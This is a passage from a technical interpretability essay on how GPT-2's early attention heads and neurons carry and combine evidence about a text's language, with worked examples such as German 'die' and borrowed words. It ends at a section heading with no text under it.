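Nearly all of GPT-2's first-layer heads favour nearby tokens to some degree, although the architecture doesn't require it. Kamoda and colleagues found two causes, both of them scores that come from the position vectors. One score rises steadily towards the current position, and the other rises and falls in waves but also peaks nearby. After the softmax, the waves almost disappear and a preference for recent tokens remains. In head 7, the attention pattern predicted from the weights matched the attention measured on web text. In head 1 it did not, because the head's preference for identical tokens outweighed the effect of position.

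Other models show a similar bias. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, measured the share of attention that goes to the previous five tokens in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and found it was larger in early layers than in later ones. This fits the idea that early layers assemble words and short phrases, and so gives the rival explanation some support. But the figure is an average over heads, so a layer with a few very narrow heads and several broad ones could produce the same share as a layer of uniformly narrow heads. GPT-2 small has such a mixture.

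Lad and colleagues also found that removing the first layer ruins a model's predictions. Because this removes every head and neuron in that layer at once, it is weak evidence about any particular head. In each Pythia layer, attention and the feed-forward layer run in parallel, so first-layer neurons receive input from only the current token. Even if Pythia has broad heads in its first layer, neurons cannot use their output before the second layer.

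### Broad heads in models with rotary encodings

GPT-2's learned position vectors are now unusual. As *RoSA* (2025) notes, modern language models widely use rotary position embeddings, which leave the residual stream alone and rotate the queries and keys inside each head. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, give the details. The model divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It turns arrow $k$ by an angle $g_k$ for every step along the text, so a query and a key that are $i - j$ tokens apart turn relative to each other by $(i-j)\,g_k$. The score is then

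$$s_{ij} = \sum_k |q_i^{(k)}|\,|k_j^{(k)}| \cos\!\big((i-j)\,g_k + \varphi_k\big),$$

where $\varphi_k$ is the angle between the two arrows before any turning. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian.

A head could produce a broad kernel with the slower pairs. At a ten-thousandth of a radian per token, a distance of 50 tokens changes the angle by 0.005 radians, which hardly affects the cosine. The head's attention then barely depends on distance, and if it also depends little on content, the head averages over the whole text. A gradual decay needs a somewhat faster pair. If a pair turns 0.02 radians per token, with aligned arrows and a maximum score of 3, a token 50 positions back gets about a quarter of the weight of the current one, and a token 100 positions back gets about 1.4%. But the cosine repeats,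 so the weight returns to its maximum after 314 tokens unless other pairs cancel it.

*AdaRoPE* (2026) supports the link between slow rotation and wide reach with a theorem that ties the usable range of frequencies to the length of the attention window. In its experiment, a single head trained on synthetic data behaved consistently with the theorem. The evidence from full-sized models is less clear. Barbero and colleagues measured the lengths of the query and key pairs in Gemma 7B, which limit how much each frequency can affect the score. The slow pairs dominated in every layer. In the first layer, two of the sixteen heads stood out for using fast pairs. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the one before it. The other fourteen could include broad heads, but a head that uses slow pairs may instead search the whole text for one particular word. Barbero and colleagues suspect that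 the slow pairs mainly serve this kind of matching by meaning.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, came closer to testing for broad averaging. They swapped blocks of a text and checked whether a head's attention stayed in place or followed the moved tokens. They proved that a head can do both only if its attention is nearly uniform, which is roughly what a language detector needs. In the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families, the heads that came closest to this relied on the fastest pairs, which seems to contradict the simple account. The two may be compatible, because a head whose scores are all small attends evenly whatever frequencies it uses. The prompts were also lists of 256 people with their favourite colours, which are very different from mixed German and English prose.

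Gibson's decomposition does not carry over to models with rotary encodings. In GPT-2, a positional kernel remains when the token vectors are set aside. Rotary encodings apply the positional effect to the content itself, so removing the content also removes the positional effect and leaves a uniform pattern, as *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) points out. A head could even prefer one token to another at even distances and reverse the preference at odd ones. Gibson took a preliminary look at Pythia and could not rule out this kind of behaviour.

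One can still measure a head's average attention at each distance over many texts. To find broad heads in a rotary model, one would compute this curve separately for German and English, then replace the earlier tokens with others from the same language and see how much the pattern changes. None of these rotary studies included that test, so it remains a conjecture that current models have early heads that average evidence about language.

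## How a head carries language evidence from one token to another

When a contextual head at "die" in "Er öffnete die" attends to "Er" and "öffnete", it still adds no information about German if its value-output circuit discards the language evidence from those tokens. The circuit depends only on two fixed matrices, so one can calculate from the model's weights whether it discards that evidence.

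### Transported scores

Suppose a head reads token $t$, and a neuron or some other later component reads the stream along a direction $r$. The token's transported score is

$$\tau_r(t) = r^{\top} W_O W_V\, E[t].$$

The value matrix $W_V$ reduces the embedding of token $t$ to 64 numbers, the output matrix $W_O$ turns these into a vector in the residual stream, and $r$ reduces that vector to one number, $\tau_r(t)$. The component would receive this amount if the head put all its attention on $t$. When the head spreads its attention over several tokens, the component receives the weighted average $\sum_j A_{ij}\,\tau_r(t_j)$. If the component responds to German, this average is the context signal.

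The same product defines a direction in embedding space, $W_V^{\top} W_O^{\top} r$. The score that the head carries from a neighbour to the component is the dot product of the neighbour's embedding with this direction. Let $v = \mu_G - \mu_N$ be the difference between the mean German and English embeddings. The average scores for German and English tokens then differ by $r^{\top} W_O W_V v$. If this difference is zero, the head transmits no average difference between the languages to this component, however well it attends.

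The formula leaves out layer normalisation and position, which Gibson includes for GPT-2 small. Normalisation before the head divides each token's vector by the vector's length. Lengths vary by about 20% in either direction, so this can shift one token's score relative to another's by as much as half. A second normalisation, before the neuron, rescales the neuron's entire input. This scale hardly varies for a given position and current token, and Gibson treats it as constant.

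The direction $r$ should be one that an actual neuron or later head reads. A researcher who instead picks $r$ to separate German from English has in effect trained a probe with 64 parameters, and such a probe will find some separation in most heads. Even a random 64-dimensional subspace keeps on average a twelfth of a direction's squared length, or 29% of its length. If embeddings vary equally in all other directions, language then stands out about 3.5 times less clearly in a single token. But averaging 50 independent tokens reduces the unrelated variation sevenfold, so a head with no specialisation in language could still output a signal twice as clear as one uncompressed embedding. A successful probe on a head's output is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the head to carry language.

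Dar and colleagues take $r$ from the vocabulary. They multiply the value-output circuit by the embedding matrix on both sides, which gives a table that estimates, for every pair of tokens, how much reading one promotes the other as the model's output. For a first-layer head, this captures only the direct effect on the prediction, so a head that passes evidence to a German-detecting neuron could look uninformative.

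### A head that reads one direction and writes another

The simplest value-output circuit has rank one, meaning that it reads a single direction $u$ and writes a single direction $z$:

$$W_O W_V = z\,u^{\top}, \qquad W_O W_V\, x = (u \cdot x)\, z.$$

In a simple example, the residual stream has three axes. The first represents language, with positive values for German and negative values for English. The second represents political topic, and the third starts empty. The head reads from the language axis, $u = (1, 0, 0)$, and writes to the empty one, $z = (0, 0, 1)$. The text is "the minister might die", and for simplicity the head does not attend to "die" itself.

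| Token | Language | Topic | Attention | Attention × language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| minister | −1 | 3 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| might | −1.5 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The head writes $(0, 0, -1.4)$ at "die". It doesn't copy the topic of "minister", because $u$ has a zero in the topic coordinate. If the embedding of "die" is $(1, 0, 0)$, which leans German, the stream becomes $(1, 0, -1.4)$. A neuron with weights $r = (1, 0, 2)$ then computes $1 - 2.8 = -1.8$, which favours English. Another neuron could weight the two signals differently, or use only one of them.

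If the head writes back to the axis it reads, $z = (1, 0, 0)$, the stream at "die" becomes $(-0.4, 0, 0)$, the sum of the two signals. A slightly English word in a neutral context would produce the same vector, so no later component can distinguish the two cases from this axis. Enlarging $W_O$ can still give context more weight, but every component that reads the axis gets the same mixture.

Writing back would also make a second-layer head with the same reading direction read −0.4 at "die" instead of 1, so the head would count "the", "minister" and "might" again through "die". With a separate axis, the head would read only the word's own signal.

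If the head wrote to a new axis, a probe built from embeddings would still read 1 at "die", and researchers might wrongly conclude that no information from the context had reached that token. Heads that write to new axes could explain why Chang and colleagues' language axes in XLM-R were stable only from layer 3 onwards, though feed-forward layers could produce the same pattern.

A real head in GPT-2 small is a sum of 64 such rank-one pieces, which Dar and colleagues call subheads. They found that the reading and writing vectors of a pair tend to be related when projected onto the vocabulary. But other sets of 64 pairs have the same sum, so a subhead that appears to read German has no special status by itself. Transported scores avoid this problem because they depend only on the complete product.

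### Extended embeddings

The six contextual heads of GPT-2 small weight positions in much the same way, so one can add up what they write for each token before averaging over tokens. With stable attention denominators, Gibson's approximation of their joint output is

$$\text{output}_i \approx \sum_{j \le i} \pi_{ij}\, g(t_j), \qquad g(t) = \sum_{h} \frac{c_h(t)}{Z_h}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, \bar{E}[t],$$

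where $h$ runs over heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The kernel $\pi$ is shared by all six, $c_h(t)$ is the token's content factor in head $h$, $Z_h$ is that head's typical denominator and $\bar{E}[t]$ is the normalised embedding. The vector $g(t)$ is the token's extended embedding. It contains everything the six heads contribute when they read $t$, already weighted by how strongly each head attends to such a token. Their output is an average of these vectors, with weights that decay over about 50 tokens.

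Multiplying $g(t)$ by a neuron's input weights gives the token's transported score for all six heads together. To test the approximation, Gibson compared its predictions with the six heads' true contributions to context-sensitive neurons on 1,000 web texts. The median correlation was 0.95, and the median share of unexplained variance was 14%. On a Bible passage, the approximation consistently underestimated the heads' contribution to a neuron for religious text, because the passage has an unusual share of stopwords.

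These tests always used "the" as the current token. A head's queries and content factors depend on the current token, so the extended embeddings at "die" may differ somewhat from those at "the".

For the neuron that separates Commonwealth from American English, "favour", "centre" and "colour" are among the highest-scoring tokens, and "favor", "center" and "color" are among the lowest. But "London", "BBC" and "NHS" also score high, and "Texas" and "baseball" score low. Another neuron's highest-scoring tokens include the Spanish words "del", "que" and "por", alongside "Mexico", "Barcelona", "Garcia", "pitcher" and "inning", so an English report on a baseball game could push this neuron in the same direction as a Spanish sentence. Both neurons receive evidence about language mixed with evidence about the subjects that usually accompany it. Gibson also picked out neurons with large scores, so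 these examples show that first-layer heads can carry language evidence, but not how much of the heads' output it makes up.

### What a crowded summary loses

A bag of words lists how often each word occurs in a text, without recording order. The six heads' output is similar because each token adds its own fixed vector, and position affects only the vector's weight. If every extended embedding had its own axis, the output would be exactly a bag of words with recent words counted more. That would take 50,257 dimensions, but the residual stream has only 768, and the six heads together can write into at most 384 dimensions, 64 per head.

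Many different bags must therefore produce the same output. Suppose the extended embeddings are unit vectors in random directions in a 384-dimensional space. The cosine between two of them is then typically about 0.05, positive or negative. We can test whether a particular token is among 50 by adding up the 50 vectors and projecting the sum onto that token's vector. The result is around 1 if the token is present and around 0 if it is absent, with a random error of about 0.36 in both cases. With a cut-off at 0.5, about 8% of absent tokens would pass, or about 4,000 across the vocabulary, so the output is nearly useless for listing the words in a text.

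Language identification requires much less of the head. A neuron needs only one weighted sum over all tokens. For that sum to imitate Naive Bayes, the score the head carries from each token should match that token's log-likelihood ratio. At most 384 adjustable numbers are available to fit 50,257 targets, one for each token in the vocabulary, so many scores will be wrong. These errors largely cancel in an average over dozens of tokens if they are unsystematic, but they add up if they have a common cause, such as a shared topic.

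Overlap also does less damage than the random model suggests. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* is one source for the general point:

 this 2026 survey notes that interference is typically small when few of the overlapping directions are active at once. And among words that tend to occur together, interference can even help. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia text, and then to reconstruct the lists. If $f_s$ is 1 when word $s$ occurs and 0 otherwise, and $w_s$ is the word's vector, the reconstruction is

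$$\hat{f}_s = \operatorname{ReLU}\Big(|w_s|^2 f_s + \sum_{q \ne s} (w_s \cdot w_q)\, f_q + b_s\Big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum over other words is the interference. The networks gave related words overlapping vectors, so that "December" in a text helped to reconstruct "Christmas". With only 200 dimensions, words formed clear clusters by meaning. With 800 the clusters weakened, but they returned when training penalised large weights.

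German words occur together far more reliably than "December" and "Christmas" do. If their extended embeddings overlapped, each word would add to a common German signal, but it would be harder to tell which German words occurred. This is an extrapolation, because Prieto and colleagues used English text and removed stopwords and most of the other function words that matter here.

### A measured case: joining word pieces

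The best causal measurement of early transport comes from a different task, recognising a word split across several tokens. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how Llama 2 7B does this by splitting English words that the model normally reads as one token. When "poor" is split as "po|or", the vector at "or" near the end of the model closely resembles the one for the intact word. The resemblance is weak when "error" is split as "err|or".

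The splits "po|or" and "err|or" both end in "or", so any difference at "or" must come from the piece before it. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero) at "or" from the "po|or" run into the "err|or" run. The final vector moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, the patch closed 53% of the gap in similarity between the unpatched run and a successful one. Copying the output from an unrelated word closed 8%.

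Three of the layer's heads accounted for most of its effect. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, and patching all three closed 39%. Nearly all of this effect came from the value vectors at the first piece, which carry the information a head takes from the token it attends to. Patching queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing. The heads attended to the same position in both runs, but the value vectors there differed. The experiment's design favours this result because each text had only a start marker and two pieces, so the heads had few positions to attend to.

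Another comparison supports the idea that the head carries over a score that depends on the token it reads. When two words shared their first piece but differed in the second, head 27 wrote nearly identical vectors at the second piece (average cosine 0.998). The cosine was 0.144 for words with different first pieces.

The three heads' outputs pointed only slightly towards the embedding of the intact word, with a mean cosine of 0.053, against −0.01 for the other heads. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so a consistent 0.053 is well above chance, but the component along the embedding accounts for only 0.3% of the output's squared length. Busigin and Pinter describe the signal as a small nudge that the feed-forward layer then combines with the current piece. The rest of the output may still be useful because, as in the rank-one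 example, a head may write along axes unrelated to the embedding. Finding out what those axes are for requires examining the components that read them.

It is unclear how far this result carries over to language identification. Busigin and Pinter ran the same patch on ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", and it closed only 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. So layer 1 moves much less relevant information between whole words. But the experiment included no pairs in which the first word completely changes the meaning of the second, as "für" and "to" do with "die". "The" and "a" barely change the meaning of "cat".

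The timing depends on how a model encodes position. In the six models with rotary encodings, patching the whole stream at the last piece closed 80% of the gap within the first few layers. The five with learned position vectors, including two large versions of GPT-2, didn't reach 80% until layer 5 to 10. Busigin and Pinter suspect that such models need several layers before their heads can locate the immediately preceding token. A broad average doesn't require that precision, so GPT-2's contextual heads could still carry language evidence in the first layer.

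In longer words, the middle pieces passed information along. Corrupting all the middle pieces of five-piece words at once reduced the final similarity by up to 21%. Narrow heads in successive layers could move language evidence the same way, each carrying it a few tokens further. The model could then combine evidence from a wide span of tokens without any one head attending to the whole span.

### Why one signal may be spread over several heads

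Every head in a layer adds its output to the same stream, so a neuron receives

$$\sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, \tau^h_r(t_j).$$

Training adjusts this total, so it doesn't favour collecting the German evidence in one head if six can each supply a part. Spreading the evidence can also help, because one head can read only 64 dimensions, while telling $n$ languages apart may take up to $n-1$. Heads also weight tokens differently, so one that gives more weight to stopwords can supply evidence that a keyword head misses.

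Some direct evidence supports the idea that heads divide work in this way. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) broke the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into simple parts, each with a specific function. Removing one part in the second layer sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. These heads read from subspaces that overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly less, and wrote to subspaces that overlapped slightly more, though Bushnaq and colleagues call these differences very weak. One possible reason for this pattern is that together the heads can carry more information than one head could.

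Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested the idea in *Progress on Attention*. They trained a replacement for an attention layer, built from many separate features that each move one piece of information between tokens. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They also looked for a typical number of dimensions per attention behaviour and found a continuous range, so nothing suggests that a language signal must be as simple as the rank-one example. They present these results as preliminary, and none of the results concerns language identification.

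Several heads may carry language evidence without all of them doing so. *Focusing on Language* (2025) estimated how much each head in three multilingual models matters for predicting text in a given language, and found that a small subset, mostly in the lower layers, mattered far more than the rest. These scores reflect everything a head does for a language, including grammar and word joining, not only carrying language evidence. Language-related work can also be concentrated in a late layer. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) found one head in layer 29 of Gemma-2-9B that contributed strongly to language-specific features.

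Scoring early heads one at a time can mislead. Six heads may each separate German from English poorly but do it well when their outputs are added, or two may carry strong signals of opposite sign that cancel at the neuron. In Llama 2, patching the three word-joining heads together closed 39% of the gap, while the effects of patching them separately add up to only 24%.

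## Combining the neighbours' evidence with the token's own

After the first attention layer, the vector at "die" contains the word's embedding plus the attention heads' outputs at that position. If the embedding favours English and the context favours German, a later component has to respond to the balance between them. A transformer can easily add the two, but giving each the right weight is harder because attention averages the neighbours' evidence instead of summing it.

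### Three routes

Suppose a neuron reads the stream along a direction $r$. Leaving out position and layer normalisation, its input at position $i$ is

$$r \cdot E[t_i] \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j<i} A^h_{ij}\,\tau^h_r(t_j) \;+\; \sum_h A^h_{ii}\,\tau^h_r(t_i) \;+\; b.$$

The first term is the token's own signal and the second is the context signal. The residual stream already holds their sum, so no component has to add them.

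The third term arises because a head also attends to its own position. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the token's own signal arrives a second time, through the value-output circuit. In a head that spreads its attention over 50 tokens, this contribution is only a few per cent of the output. It is probably much larger in heads 1 and 5 of GPT-2 small, because they attend to copies of the current token and the current token matches itself. Attention can also move the token's own signal onto the axis that carries the context signal, which plain addition cannot do.

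The last route is the neuron's threshold. With $b = -4$, the neuron stays near zero until the evidence for German exceeds 4, and then its output grows. The bias can also take the place of the prior log-odds in Naive Bayes. If German is rare in the model's input, the bias should be more negative, so that the neuron needs more evidence to activate.

### French words and French contexts

To predict the next word, a model often needs to know about the word and its context separately. After "She ate a baguette", the next word is almost certainly English, although "baguette" is French. After "Bon weekend", it is probably French. Give the word and the context a score each, positive for French and negative for English:

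| Case | Word | Context | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| French word in French text | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| French word in English text | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| English word in French text | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| A number at the start of a text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a shared axis, a neuron can read only the sum of the word and context signals, so the last three cases look the same. Separate axes, $w$ for the word and $c$ for the context, keep them distinct. A neuron that computes $\operatorname{ReLU}(w - c - 2)$ outputs 2 for a French word in English text and 0 in every other row. Swapping $w$ and $c$ gives a neuron that responds only to an English word in French text.

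In GPT-2 small, the six contextual heads can write into at most half of the residual stream's dimensions, so they leave any language evidence in the other half unchanged, though other heads may write there. One could use the weights to measure how much the neighbours' evidence overlaps with the token's own, by passing the direction $v$ that separates German from English embeddings through the six heads' value-output circuits and measuring the angle between the result and $v$. A small angle would mean that the heads write the neighbours' evidence in nearly the same direction as the token's own, and a right angle would mean that they write it in an orthogonal direction.

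### Sums and averages at "die"

Take the German sentence "Er öffnete Anna schnell die Tür" ("He quickly opened the door for Anna") and stop at "die". Treat each word as one token and invent scores for German over English, in log-odds: +3 for "Er", +4 for "öffnete", 0 for "Anna" and +3 for "schnell". Let the own signal of "die" be −0.5, slightly towards English, so that the context has something to overturn. (Judged by frequency, "die" would favour German.)

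Naive Bayes adds the four neighbours' signals to get 10. Adding the signal from "die" itself, −0.5, gives 9.5, or odds of about 13,000 to 1 for German. A head that attends equally to the four neighbours outputs their average, 2.5, and adding the signal from "die" gives 2, or odds of about 7 to 1. If the head also attends to "die" with equal weight, it outputs $9.5/5 = 1.9$.

Both methods favour German, and the neuron could multiply the average by 4 to recover the sum. But suppose the text is only "schnell die". The single neighbour has a score of 3, so the average is 3, which is higher than with four neighbours even though there is less evidence. Multiplying by 4 would give 12, when the sum is only 3. No fixed multiplier works for every length of text, because the average doesn't show how many neighbours went into it.

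Yu and Ha (2026), in *What Softmax Throws Away*, state the general rule that if every item a head reads occurs $r$ times instead of once, the output does not change, because the weighted sum and the denominator both grow by a factor of $r$. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves a related result for transformers without position information or a restriction to earlier tokens. Such transformers represent the sequences "10" and "1100" identically, since both are half ones and half zeros.

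Yu and Ha's remedy replaces the denominator, the sum of the unnormalised weights $m_j$, with $(\sum_j m_j^p)^{1/p}$. With $p = 1$ this is ordinary attention. With a larger $p$, a head that attends equally to $n$ tokens multiplies their average by $n^{1-1/p}$. At $p = 2$, the single neighbour would give 3 and the four neighbours 5. Yu and Ha used values from 1.02 to 1.3, mainly on networks of interactions that change over time. Predictions of future links improved in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. In another application, a later layer normalisation could erase the added information. GPT-2 also normalises after attention, but it rescales the embedding and the heads' output together, which preserves their relative size.

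### What a start token could restore

A start token that carries no evidence can restore part of this information, because it leaves the ordinary tokens only the share $n/(n+S)$ of the attention. If the neighbours' scores are $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the head delivers their average multiplied by that share:

$$\frac{s_1 + \dots + s_n}{n + S}.$$

With $S = 4$, one neighbour gives $3/5 = 0.6$ and four give $10/8 = 1.25$, so more evidence now produces a stronger signal.

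| Method | One neighbour | Four neighbours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes sum | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Equal attention | 3 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Start token, weight 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Start token, weight 4 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 2.1 |
| Start token, weight 20 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 2.9 |

These numbers are calculated from the formula as an illustration, not measured in any model. While $n$ is much smaller than $S$, the denominator hardly changes, so the output is nearly proportional to the sum. Once $n$ is much larger than $S$, the output is an ordinary average again. With a heavier start token, the output therefore approximates Naive Bayes up to a larger $n$, but the signal is smaller and the neuron has to amplify it.

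With $S = 4$ and a neuron that multiplies the context signal by 5, "schnell die" gets a total of $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$, the same as Naive Bayes gives. The longer sentence gets 5.75, while Naive Bayes gives 9.5. This shortfall may not matter, because Naive Bayes is overconfident about real text.

Researchers have found start tokens in similar roles, though in small models and on artificial tasks. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) constructs a head that attends equally to all positions, including the start token, and so computes a count divided by the number of positions. This is the table's case of weight 1. In models trained to count, *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) found that the start token has a special role in the learned attention, and *Contextual Counting* (2024) found that it acts as a constant term. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes the start token as a source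 of pseudo-counts, imaginary observations that keep an estimate from becoming extreme when there are few real ones. A start token of weight 4 likewise acts like four imaginary neighbours that favour neither language.

In GPT-2 the first token gets enough attention for this. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) cites a 2019 measurement by Vig and Belinkov that put its share at 57%. That figure is not specific to the contextual heads, whose attention to the start token matters mainly in the first 50 tokens or so. A common explanation for the high share is that a head's attention must go somewhere even when no token is relevant, so the attention alone is not evidence that the model keeps track of text length.

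### Belief updating in small transformers

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that has the same structure as language identification and whose right answer can be computed exactly. The data come from a hidden process with three states. Each state favours one of three symbols, and the process occasionally switches state. An observer sees only the symbols and has to infer the current state, much as a reader infers the language from the words.

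The ideal observer updates its beliefs one symbol at a time, each time starting from the result of the last update. A single attention layer cannot do this, because it reads all positions at once. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what it could do instead. It can start from the long-run probabilities of the states and add a separate correction for each symbol seen:

$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big].$$

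Here $S_d$ is the state at the current position $d$, and $z_s$ is the symbol at position $s$. Older symbols count for less because the state may have changed since. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ per step, each step multiplies a correction by $1 - 3x$. With $x = 0.15$ this factor is 0.55, and after five steps 5% of the correction remains.

They then trained one-layer transformers to predict the next symbol and examined what attention had learned. The attention weights decayed with distance at close to the predicted rate and hardly depended on the symbols. The vectors the head wrote fell into three clusters, one per symbol. After attention, the residual stream matched the formula closely when the symbols were moderately informative, and less closely otherwise. The feed-forward layer then transformed this approximation into something close to the ideal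 observer's beliefs. An earlier study, *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), had already found such beliefs in trained transformers but had not shown how attention builds them.

Under the hypothesis, the contextual heads and the neurons divide the work in this same way. Piotrowski and colleagues' equations also include the self-reading route, since they split the current symbol's evidence between its embedding and the head's reading of the symbol's own position. The embeddings lay near the origin of the space that represents beliefs, so most of that evidence probably came through the head.

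The models also compensated for the averaging, and they did so without a start token. At the second position a head has only two symbols to read, so the first one gets an unusually large weight. The vector that the head wrote for a symbol in first place was correspondingly smaller, which brought its contribution back to about the right size. GPT-2 has learned position vectors too and could use the same method. (One detail remains unexplained. At the first two positions, the embeddings pointed in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts.)

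We can use the decay rate to judge roughly whether a kernel suits language identification. If text switches between two languages with probability 0.01 per token, the decay factor is $1 - 2 \times 0.01 = 0.98$ per token, so 36% of a correction remains after 50 tokens. A kernel that decays over about 50 tokens, like that of GPT-2's contextual heads, would therefore suit text that changes language about once every hundred tokens. Most text changes language far less often, but the same heads also summarise topics, which change more quickly, so their kernel may be a compromise between the two.

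These models' embeddings were parallel to the vectors that the head wrote, so word and context shared the same axes. This probably doesn't carry over to language models. Sharing axes does no harm in this task, because the next symbol depends only on the hidden state. In language, the next word also depends on the current one, so it helps to represent word and context separately.

The scheme also adds probabilities rather than log-odds. In the "die" example, a score of +3 raises the probability of German from 0.5 to 0.95, a correction of 0.45. Adding the corrections for all five words to 0.5 gives 1.76, which is not a valid probability, so the feed-forward layer would have to apply a strongly nonlinear correction. Adding log-odds avoids this problem.

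We could tell from GPT-2's weights which scheme it is closer to. A word 1,000 times as frequent in German as in English has a log-likelihood ratio of 6.9, while a word 20 times as frequent has a ratio of 3. Their probability corrections are nearly the same (0.50 and 0.45). If a neuron's scores for two such words differ by a factor of about two, the model is adding something like log-odds.

### Neurons that respond to context in GPT-2

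The most direct evidence from a real language model is Gibson's search for contextual neurons in GPT-2 small. The search uses only the model's weights, except for the typical size of the six heads' attention denominators, which Gibson measured on a single calibration text with an ordinary share of stopwords. Matrix multiplication alone then gives each token's transported score, or contribution, for every first-layer neuron.

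A neuron counted as contextual if its 20th-largest contribution, ignoring the sign, was above 5, and at least 100 neurons qualified. Gibson then gave each neuron's 50 top tokens to the language model DeepSeek-R1 and asked it for a label. Most labels are topics, such as astronomy, cooking, American football or legal statutes, and few concern language. The contextual heads in the model Gibson studied seem to mainly recognise topics, as one would expect after training on mostly English text.

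The clearest example involving a language variety is neuron 704, which distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Its top tokens include "whilst", "programme", "behaviour" and "isation", and its bottom tokens include "gotten", "mom", "toward" and "izations". The word pieces "recogn", "emphas" and "organis" are also near the top, while the whole word "recognize" is near the bottom. This is probably because GPT-2's vocabulary has "recognize" as a single token but splits "recognise", so the piece "recogn" suggests British spelling. Word pieces might often be evidence of German in the same way, because GPT-2 splits many German words.

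Neuron 704 did not respond to the calibration text, so the search found it from the weights, not from an example of British prose. Neuron 300 also detects British English. According to the original description of the contextual heads, the two neurons write in opposite directions and may partly cancel, so the effect of removing only one could be misleading.

The evidence for a Spanish detector is weaker. Neuron 821's top tokens mix Spanish function words with names and baseball terms, and its automatic label is "Latin American Culture and Locations". Comparing its activations on a Spanish cookery text and an English report about Mexican baseball would show whether it responds more to the language or to the subject.

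Gibson's median correlation of 0.95 between predicted and true contributions supports the claim that context reaches the current token. It doesn't support the claim that this context is combined with the token's own signal, because the current token was always "the" and its signal never varied.

The original description of the contextual heads includes a test of the whole sum. The prediction added the context estimate to the contributions of the current token's embedding and position, and treated the other heads as if they attended only to the current token. For a neuron that responds to religious texts, the prediction followed the general trend of the neuron's input and was mostly right about whether the neuron was active. At individual positions it was off by about 0.5 in either direction. A token with a contribution of 5 and a kernel weight of 2% adds 0.1 to the input, so the error is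 as large as the effect of five such tokens. An error of this size is tolerable in a passage full of religious words, but it could hide the effect of two or three German words.

Fixing the current token also seriously limits the results for "die", especially for heads 0 and 2, which appeared to vary most with the current token in the original description. The results come from one small model trained mostly on English. A neuron that detects German in another model has been tested more directly.

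### Borrowed words and changes of language

The word "Weltanschauung" in an English essay shows why the weighting matters. Suppose positive scores favour German and negative scores favour English. The word itself scores +6, and each of the 50 tokens before it scores −3. Naive Bayes adds all the scores and gets −144, which strongly favours English. A neuron that adds the average context score to the word's own score gets $-3 + 6 = +3$ and classifies the text as German. To classify it as English, the neuron has to weight the context average more than twice as heavily as the word's score. With a weight of 5, the total is $5 \times (-3) + 6 = -9$.

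That weight becomes a handicap when the text really does change language. Let an English text switch to German, with German tokens scoring +3, and let the head attend equally to the last 50 tokens. After $k$ German tokens the average is $-3 + 0.12k$. At the next German token, a neuron that weights the context by 5 receives

$$5\,(-3 + 0.12k) + 3 = -12 + 0.6k,$$

which does not become positive until $k$ exceeds 20. With a weight of 1 the input is $0.12k$, positive almost at once, but this is the neuron that misread "Weltanschauung".

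No choice of weights removes this conflict at the first foreign word, because a borrowed word and the start of a German passage can look exactly alike there. The best guess depends on how often each occurs. A few words later, the narrow heads can help because they react faster than the broad heads. A neuron that gives the two kinds of head opposite weights would detect the change. It would not respond to a single borrowed word but might respond to a borrowed phrase. Whether GPT-2 has such a neuron is an open question.

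There is some evidence from a larger model that context and word have opposing effects when their languages differ. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors down into many features, to find features specific to one language. It also tested sentences whose final noun had been replaced with its equivalent in another language. In Gemma 2 2B, a Spanish beginning lowered the activation of the French feature at a French noun and of the Korean feature at a Korean noun. This would be expected if the model adds the two signals, but a strong context could also suppress the word's signal in some other way. The comparison does not identify the heads responsible, and it used only five sentences per language.

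Language features also change before a model switches language in its own output, but this change more likely reflects the language the model is about to write than the language it has read. *SASFT* (2025) reports that when models unexpectedly switched to Chinese, the input to a Chinese feature had risen gradually over the preceding tokens. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found the same in five models, and subtracting the feature's direction just before the switch made switching less frequent. An average over the tokens read so far cannot easily explain the rise, because the Chinese tokens had not yet appeared. A probe in a late layer could confuse the language of the text so far with the language the model is about to write.

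### Short contexts and close relatives

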